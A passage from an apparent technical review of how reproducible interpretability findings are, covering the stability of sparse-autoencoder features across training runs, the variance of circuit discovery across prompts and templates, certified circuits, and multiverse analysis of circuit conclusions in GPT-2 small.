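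Lim and colleagues screen SAE features with less compute by predicting their stability from six measurements of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the method ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each feature is active. The best single measurement was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours, and features with closer neighbours were more likely to reappear in other SAEs. The test excluded features that appeared in only one of the two other SAEs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

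The predictor worked almost as well on a larger Pythia model. On GPT-2 small, it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the measurements for that model. The predictor can help researchers choose which features to study, but it does not replace retraining.

### Unreal features or the wrong unit?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. If the model had such a list and SAEs could find it, two SAEs trained on the same data should agree much more often than they do.

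Others think that researchers are counting the wrong objects. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, lie in similar regions of activation space in every run. Different SAEs may describe the same region with different axes. For example, suppose a model stores some information in three dimensions. One SAE describes them with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with

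$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1) \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2) \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

Both sets of directions cover the same space. But the highest cosine between any direction in one set and any in the other is 0.67, so no feature replicates at a threshold of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen with artificial data. They created 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first group almost every time, but features from the plane had a replication rate of about 0.25. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

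Agreement between regions also needs a baseline. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width. A random region with that many dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of evenly spread directions, so only agreement above that level is evidence of replication.

Circuits show a similar dependence on the unit. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, detect repeated sequences. It reports which components appeared in at least four of five circuits from different random seeds, as a share of those that appeared in any:

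| Component | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) |
| MLPs | 45 of 47 (96%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| Neurons | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

In these models, a claim about heads would look well replicated but a claim about neurons would not. This is partly because the ESM-3 circuits contained 46 MLPs on average, out of only 47 that appeared in any circuit, so they could differ little in which MLPs they included.

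A third possibility is that effects replicate even when features do not. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) trained three networks to solve each of six physical equations, such as the heat equation, and three SAEs for each network. Only 1–2% of SAE features had a match with a cosine above 0.7, and the average cosine was 0.33 to 0.37. The best match among 512 random directions in a layer of the same width would have a cosine of about 0.26, so the SAEs agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

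The researchers then removed individual features and measured the smallest fraction of the solution that contained 80% of the resulting change. For the heat equation, this fraction averaged 17%, compared with 70% when they removed a main direction of variance instead. They conclude that this concentration of effects is a stable property of the network, regardless of which features an SAE finds.

Their evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. They compared the concentration across retrained networks but not across retrained SAEs, and they ran the interventions on only the first of each network's three SAEs. They also state that the standard deviation across networks was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the main results list standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between the physical quantities tested. Repeating the interventions with all three SAEs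 would test the claim directly.

Low replication might also result from a fixable fault in the training method. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same features, apart from their order and sign. Jedryszek and Crook came closer to this on Pythia-70M by penalising large weights, which raised the share of active features common to three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

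That improvement is smaller than it sounds, because most features died during training. In one configuration, the number of active features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the SAE being smaller.

A low replication rate is strong evidence against a claim that one direction is the model's "honesty feature". It is much weaker evidence that the model does not represent honesty, since the information may lie in a region that each SAE divides differently. Authors who prefer that explanation should name the region, give a rule for matching it between runs, and report its replication rate. Otherwise they can always explain away a failed replication by choosing a larger unit.

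### Models trained only once

Large models are too expensive to retrain for an interpretability study, so most exist as a single run. Whether this matters depends on whether a claim describes one particular model or generalises to others, a distinction Trott draws. If a company wants to know how its deployed model decides to refuse a request, the answer would still be correct even if a retrained copy used a different mechanism. Researchers still need to retrain their SAEs, which costs much less. Paulo and Belrose did this for Llama 3 8B, and their 30% figure measures how much SAEs trained on the same model agree, not how much two Llama models would.

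To support a claim about language models in general, authors can test the mechanism in smaller models that exist in several seeds. This assumes that the result also holds in large models, and the evidence for that is mixed. Trott found that the timing of one type of head was similar across model sizes, which supports the assumption. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads were less similar across seeds in deeper models, so small models may overstate the replication rate.

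Researchers can also look for the same mechanism in other developers' large models. Finding it despite different data and architecture is better evidence of generality than finding it in another seed, but if it is absent, they can't tell whether the seed, the data or the architecture was responsible. Checkpoints from one training run are a poor substitute for separately trained models because they share their starting weights and most of their training history.

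Authors should list the number of runs separately for the model, the fine-tuning and the SAE. Otherwise, a paper could report "five seeds" for five SAEs trained on one model, and readers might take the result as evidence about five models.

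## Reporting agreement dataset by dataset

A finding that reappears in every training run may still hold only for the prompts researchers used to test it. Reporting agreement separately for each dataset would reveal this.

### How an average can hide disagreement

Suppose researchers test two circuits on 100 prompts from each of three sentence templates. The table gives invented faithfulness scores, in percent.

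| Circuit (invented) | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Q | 100 | 100 | 40 | 80 |

The averages are equal, but Q mostly fails on template 3. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. With only ten prompts from template 3, Q would score 97% without any change to the circuit.

Averaging can also distort the search for a circuit. If an edge raises the logit difference by 2 on one template and lowers it by 2 on another, its average effect is 0. A method that ranks edges by average effect will leave it out, even though it matters on both templates.

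Pooling can create a pattern that no single group shows. In the 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from five models, a circuit's relative size had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of its edges common to all conditions. Within single models, the correlation averaged 0.01, so the pooled figure reflected differences between the models.

### A neuron that changed meaning with the dataset

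In an early example, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. For a given neuron in the last layer, they read the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only the Quora data could reasonably have called neuron 221 a song neuron.

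Two people then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. There was also a pattern in 82% of the sets for arbitrary directions in activation space, so finding one for a neuron was no evidence that the neuron was a special unit.

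Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The datasets occupy different regions of activation space, so the sentences that most activate a neuron come from a different region in each dataset. Nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten often share a topic whether or not the neuron encodes it. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs in a single dataset. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within single datasets and for 1.9% in all four at once, compared with about 0.5% expected if the datasets were unrelated.

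The experiment used one vector per sentence and a few neurons, so its percentages may not apply to other models. But researchers who name SAE features can run the same check by reading passages from several datasets.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

The choice of prompts also affects circuits. Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as the estimation of an unknown quantity, the average effect of each edge $e$ over all prompts of a given kind:

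$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\left[S(e, x, x')\right]$$

$S$ is the effect of patching the edge's value from the corrupted prompt $x'$ into the run on the clean prompt $x$. Researchers have only a sample of prompts, so they average $S$ over that sample and keep the edges with the largest scores.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from gradients, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean.

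The selection step magnifies this noise. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, and the circuit can include only one of them. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the selection step picks the weaker edge about 24% of the time.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure agreement between circuits. They drew a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the whole circuit search. They did this 100 times, without retraining the model, and averaged the Jaccard index over pairs of circuits. In separate tests they used newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They searched with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the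 corrupted and clean prompts.

The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 across generated datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. The detailed results cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, except for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. One of the tasks is subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Generated datasets | Paraphrases |
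|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

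The three headline averages do not cover the same cases, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five combinations with all three tests, the bootstrap average is 0.43, even further below the other two, which are 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 small also needs checking, because the study reports a KL divergence of 0 between those circuits and the full model, which is hard to reconcile with a different answer on 8% of prompts.

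### Why the bootstrap figure is lowest

Méloux and colleagues attribute the low figure to noise in the edge scores. The average depends heavily on which prompts are sampled, whereas the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording.

That explains why bootstrap circuits differ, but not why they differ more than circuits from new datasets. A bootstrap sample of $n$ prompts is about as noisy as a fresh sample of $n$ prompts, so circuits from new datasets of the same size should agree no better, and any real differences between the datasets should make them agree less. Some other condition, such as the number of prompts, probably changed too. The error rates also suggest this, since on IOI, circuits in the untuned Llama gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and on 15% with generated datasets. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore not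 a clean comparison of sampling noise with a change of data.

The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and reporting a caveat otherwise. Only one of the eight combinations meets this criterion, and its perfect score is doubtful.

How hard it is to reach 0.8 depends on circuit size. If two circuits have $k$ edges each and differ in one, their Jaccard index is $(k-1)/(k+1)$. Two circuits of 100 edges reach 0.8 if they share at least 89, but two circuits of eight edges reach it only if they are identical. Some of the Llama circuits for IOI had fewer than eight edges. A high score also doesn't measure agreement on new templates, because every bootstrap sample reuses the templates in the original data.

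### Reducing the sampling noise

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the noise to the scoring rule. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. Let $a_k$ be an activation after $k$ steps and $g_k$ the gradient of the output metric at that point. EAP-IG and the new rule, CEAP, score the activation as follows:

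$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, while CEAP weights each step by how much the activation changes in that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 8 and then to 10, and the gradient is 1 during the first step and 0 during the second. The activation has changed the metric by 8, which matches CEAP's result, but EAP-IG gives 5.

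Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the effect of patching them, while EAP-IG does not always do so. They also compared the two rules on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples about as much as, or more than, those found with EAP-IG, and were about as faithful. They kept templates separate, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 0.561 average.

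### Templates that use different circuits

Better scoring may not remove the variation caused by paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

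They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. An intervention on a circuit found with some templates might fail on others.

This seems to conflict with the paraphrase score of 0.799, but that score leaves out the agreement task, where the split was clearest. It also compares circuits found from whole datasets, so if each dataset contains a similar mix of phrasings, the averaged circuit can be stable even though the model uses a different circuit for each phrasing.

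Training models with most weights set to zero did not clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap could mean that the model reuses components for several algorithms rather than merging those algorithms into one.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with low overlap can share a mechanism. They varied how often the tokens in a copying task occur in the training data. Each prompt contained five tokens, followed by a target, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, and the model had to supply the target. The researchers used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition with tokens sampled by their natural frequency. They drew three sets of prompts per condition for each of five Pythia models, which gave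 the 75 circuits.

They then tested whether edges that looked specific to one band did anything specific. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added those found only in band $b$, and measured the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on } b}$$

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
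|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Repeated searches within one band gave an overlap of only 0.385, close to the 0.366 between bands. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from the search itself, so the low overlap is weak evidence of specialised circuits. In the largest model, the "specific" edges raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and 73 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The small advantage on their own band disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation.

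In another test, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. However, models settled on rare tokens in later layers than on common ones.

As a positive control for the transfer test, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under one rule and 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. Transfer efficiency was −6%. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

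On subject–verb agreement, transfer efficiency between frequency bands was 94–99%. One of the five models kept a significant 1.9-point advantage on the home band.

These results make low overlap weaker evidence of different mechanisms, but they do not refute the claim about templates. Changing token frequency does not change sentence structure, and overlap between bands was never close to zero. Wu and colleagues also describe one case in which patching a circuit found on one prompt was meant to favour plural verbs but favoured singular verbs on another prompt. Systematic transfer tests between the two groups of templates would show whether that case is typical.

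The averages in the frequency study also hide how much transfer depends on its direction. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others. But circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common tokens, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. The circuits may share a mechanism, but a reader who wants to use one on rare tokens needs the separate scores.

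### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Transfer scores also depend on how much of the model stays intact during the test. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit contains one, source-level evaluation keeps all 200.

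Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the set of edges common to all five conditions at both edge level and source level. Its accuracy was 12–62% at edge level and 51–99% at source level, and the gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. Under source-level evaluation, a very incomplete set of edges could look like a nearly complete circuit.

The 85-point figure applies to this core, not to a whole circuit. The complete circuits in the largest model averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points on average. Authors should use the edge-level score for any claim about particular edges and treat the source-level score as an upper bound.

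### The spread across single prompts

Even within one template, faithfulness can vary enormously from prompt to prompt, as Miller and colleagues found on IOI. Wu and colleagues argue that this spread is largely an effect of the metric. They measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right|$$

where $Q_M$ is the change in the full model's output metric between the corrupted and clean prompts, and $Q_C$ is the change for the circuit. As with a mean of ratios, a small denominator can inflate this score far beyond the actual gap. If $Q_M$ is 0.01 and $Q_C$ is 0.21, $U$ is 20, although the two differ by only 0.20. If $Q_M$ is 0.80 and $Q_C$ is 0.40, $U$ is only 0.5, but the difference is twice as large.

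Their data fit this explanation. One agreement prompt had a $U$ of about 20 even when the circuit was found for that prompt alone. Across prompts, high values of $U$ went with small values of $Q_M$, while the plain difference tended to be larger when $Q_M$ was large.

However, part of the effect comes from the network. When $Q_M$ is small, the most important edges contribute much less than usual but the minor ones only slightly less, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total contribution. On prompts where the model scores one answer only slightly above another, the omitted edges could determine which answer it gives.

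### Do circuits explain a model's errors?

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues divided prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model in each group. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. The table gives results under mean ablation. ACDC is the automatic search by Conmy and colleagues, and Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

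| IOI circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model makes so few errors that the 26-head circuit matches it on about 98.8% of all prompts despite failing to reproduce most of those errors. When the model gives the wrong name, the circuit usually gives the right one, so it reproduces fewer errors than a random choice between the two names, which would reproduce half.

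The gap did not appear on every task. On the docstring task, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69% of errors and 66% of correct answers. Models also tend to make errors when they only slightly prefer one answer, and such answers are easy to disturb. On a set of science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's edges matched 80% of correct answers and 55% of errors. Among correct answers where the model's preference was as slight as in its errors, the circuit matched only 47%. On IOI, though, circuits still reproduced errors less often than correct answers after the same adjustment for preference strength.

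Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of heads and token positions to the 26-head circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reproduced only 20% of the errors. The omitted heads therefore carried information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

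This limits how far researchers can dismiss the spread across prompts. An extreme ratio may be harmless, but an explanation of the model's behaviour should also cover the prompts on which its answers are uncertain or wrong.

### Guarantees against small changes to the data

Bootstrap results describe the samples that researchers happened to draw. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead offers a guarantee, using a method that works with any procedure for finding circuits.

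1. They delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. They find a circuit with the examples that remain.
3. They repeat this many times and count how often each component appears.
4. They certify a component as in the circuit if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as out if the share of votes against it does. Otherwise they leave it undecided.

They prove that, at a chosen level of confidence, a certified decision holds for every dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions:

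$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula follows from requiring a component's share of the votes to stay above one half, given that $r$ edits can change that share by at most $1 - p^r$.

With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.9$, the guarantee covers $r = 4$ edits. Even near-unanimous votes would raise $r$ only to 6. Covering more edits requires deleting more of the data, which leaves fewer examples for each search. Six edits affect only 0.6% of a dataset of 1,000 prompts, so the guarantee does not extend to a new dataset or template. It also covers only the stability of the procedure, so a method that makes the same mistake on every sample would pass.

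Leaving out unstable components still had practical benefits. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges than uncertified ones, with equal or better accuracy. In image classifiers, they were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images and used up to 41% fewer neurons. These figures are the best cases, so researchers who use the method should still report results for each dataset.

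### What to report

The main table should have a row for each dataset or template. Here is an invented example for a circuit found on template A.

| Template (invented) | Overlap across bootstrap samples | Overlap with A's circuit | Accuracy of its own circuit | Accuracy of A's circuit | Model errors that A's circuit reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | – | 91% | 91% | 20 of 50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.35 | 92% | 90% | 18 of 45 |
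| C | 0.74 | 0.33 | 90% | 35% | 3 of 60 |

The overlap scores for B and C are almost the same, but A's circuit works on B and fails on C. If B's circuit also works on A, the authors could claim one mechanism for both datasets. They should treat C separately.

A full report would include the following.

1. Data: the number of prompts in each row, how the authors chose the templates, and the full model's performance on each. At least one template should play no part in finding the circuit.
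2. Structural agreement: overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples within each template, and overlap between templates, with circuit sizes and a random baseline.
3. Functional agreement: the accuracy or faithfulness of every circuit on every template, at edge level.
4. Errors: agreement with the model on its correct and incorrect answers separately, with the number of each.
5. Spread: the median and the middle half of the prompts, together with the worst template and the worst prompts. Plain differences should accompany any ratios.

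The lowest-scoring of many templates will look bad partly by chance. If a circuit's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 templates and authors test 25 prompts from each, the lowest score will be about 78% on average. Authors should retest the lowest-scoring template on new prompts before concluding that the circuit fails there.

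## Varying all the analysis choices at once

Most of the tests so far change one choice at a time. But choices can interact, so a conclusion that holds when researchers change either of two settings alone may fail when they change both. Researchers can check for such failures with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which they run every defensible combination of choices and report how the result varies.

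### Specifications and specification curves

Researchers call each combination of choices a specification. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) counts a specification as reasonable if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another. For instance, $\log(x+1)$ and $\log(x+1.1)$ count as duplicates.

One of their examples is a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Five decisions, such as which storms to exclude and how to rate the femininity of a name, gave 1,728 reasonable specifications. The top panel of a specification curve sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, and the bottom panel marks the choices behind each one. Here the estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant in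 that direction. If names had no effect, about 86 would be significant on average, counting both directions.

The specifications all use the same data, so they aren't independent tests. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the hurricanes, rerun all 1,728 specifications, and repeat this many times to see what the curves look like when names have no effect.

Researchers disagree about how to read the results. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish analyses that count estimates from those that ask which choices produced them, and they favour the second. How often a result appears depends on which specifications the researchers included, so the most common result is not necessarily the most likely to be correct. The paper describes a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications that appeared to show the field's findings were fragile. A critic objected that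 many of the specifications were unjustified, and removing most of these made the estimates more stable.

The method has since spread to machine learning. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) used it to show that claims about which training algorithm is better depend heavily on the learning rate. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposed it as a defence against "fairness hacking", which means choosing settings that make a model look fair.

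Cost is also less of an obstacle than it was. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents list the defensible choices behind ten published management, finance and economics studies, reject invalid ones before seeing any estimates, and run the rest. This cost tens of dollars per study. In two of the ten, no valid specification preserved both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result.

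### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale applied the method to circuits for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. The EU AI Act motivated this work because it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions. A circuit is useful for this only if a second competent analyst would describe the model in a compatible way.

The study varied seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation.

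| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, which the search uses to score edges | 7 |
| Ablation operator | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4, for the five operators that use one |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold that determines circuit size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Ablation and corruption together give $5 \times 4 + 2 = 22$ combinations, so the full grid has $7 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$ specifications. An error in the software library made one discovery objective crash every time, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these (52%), and the remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit.

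A fixed program then classified each circuit by whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. This gives nine possible conclusions.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different conclusions. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to conclusion $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

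Suppose ten specifications give "early" six times, "late" three times and "middle" once. They form 90 ordered pairs, of which $6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 0 = 36$ agree. The flip rate is $1 - 36/90$, or 60%.

With $k$ possible conclusions and many specifications, the flip rate can't rise much above $1 - 1/k$. For nine conclusions the limit is about 89%, so a reader needs to know $k$ to judge whether a flip rate is high.

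Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. The most common conclusion, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41% of specifications, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, from 28%. Mahale proposes that a circuit should count as regulatory evidence only if the most common conclusion covers at least 80%, 90% or 95% of specifications, depending on the regulator's tolerance, and 41% is below all three thresholds.

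The circuits also differed, with the median pair sharing only 4% of its edges, although average overlap was well above chance. Much of the low overlap comes from differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Mahale's counts imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other, which by itself limits their overlap to 4%.

### What fixing one choice achieves

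To find out how much a standard would help, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs with the same option for one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

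Holding the metric constant reduces disagreement most, but more than half of the pairs still disagree. The 59.4% figure also mainly reflects one metric, comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance falls when the circuit is removed. Comprehensiveness produced a circuit in nearly every specification, while the other three metrics failed to in 63–78% of theirs, so about 77% of the pairs behind the figure use comprehensiveness. A standard based on another metric could give a different figure.

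Fixing the seed changes almost nothing. The seed only selects prompts, so this result is not evidence about whether a circuit would reappear in a retrained model. It also doesn't show that circuits are insensitive to the sample of prompts, because two specifications with the same seed still differ in most other ways, and those differences could hide the effect of the sample.

The choices that most affect a circuit's size are different from the one that most affects the conclusion. The interaction between the ablation operator and the type of corrupted prompt explained 79% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and the metric explained 0.7%. This can happen partly because the conclusion uses only three broad size classes, so a circuit can double in size without changing class. The conclusion also depends on the circuit's layers, and it can reverse if the circuit moves from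 early to late layers while staying the same size.

A second reason is that fixing half of an interaction may achieve nothing. Here is an invented example of circuit sizes, in edges:

| | Corrupted prompts A | Corrupted prompts B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Operator 2 | 10,000 | 10 |

A standard that specified only the operator, or only the prompts, would still allow both sizes. Specifying both would settle the matter.

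Mahale concludes that a standards body guided by circuit size would standardise the ablation operator and barely improve the stability of the conclusions. That follows from the table, which only shows the effect of fixing one choice at a time. Fixing the operator and the corrupted prompts together might help much more, because the pair strongly determines circuit size. The results are a good argument against standardising a single item, but they don't show how well standardising several would work.

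If a standard led researchers to agree, their agreement would not show that the standard is right, either. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents the same financial data and hypotheses. The agents' estimates differed, and written peer review by other agents barely changed the spread. The estimates converged only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because the agents imitated those reports.

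### How circuit size distorts the comparison with chance

Mahale also generated random circuits of the same sizes and ran them through the same program. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, discovered circuits had a lower flip rate than random ones (27.5% versus 42.3%). Over the whole grid, discovered circuits had the higher flip rate (73.2% versus 67.7%), which makes circuit discovery seem less stable than chance if circuit size is ignored.

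| Edges in circuit | Discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 heads and MLPs, so the program always gives it the same conclusion. This trivial stability lowers the overall flip rate of random circuits.

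The 27.5% is an average of flip rates that vary widely with circuit size. About 89% of the equal-size pairs are circuits of either 10 edges, where the flip rate is 45%, or 10,000 edges, where it is 0%. For circuits of up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate is between 34% and 58%, a range that is more useful than the average to a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand.

Circuit size also explains much of the contradiction between early-layer and late-layer conclusions. The discovered circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same conclusion, which was "early and distributed", judging by the counts. They account for 2,692 of the 3,107 specifications that reached it. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains 31% of the model's edges, so it does little to narrow down where the behaviour is located.

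When Mahale removed size from the conclusion and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold set before the main run.

### Do the circuits behave differently?

Bayat Makou and colleagues present evidence that circuits with different edges can do the same job, which is the strongest challenge to the flip rate. If that were true here, a change of conclusion might reflect only which of several equivalent circuits the search happened to find.

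Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement is expected by chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 60% of the time will agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

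A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale reported a kappa of 0.015 and took it as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

But many of these circuits barely perform the task. Average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. Two circuits that are close to guessing will have a kappa near 0 even if both are fragments of the same mechanism. The comprehensiveness metric may partly explain the low accuracy, because a circuit that the model needs can score well on it even if the circuit can't do the task alone.

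Most of the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared worked, and they came from a single search method, so the two results are compatible. A better test would take the circuits from Mahale's grid that perform well under one common evaluation and measure whether they transfer to one another's prompts.

### How far the 73% applies

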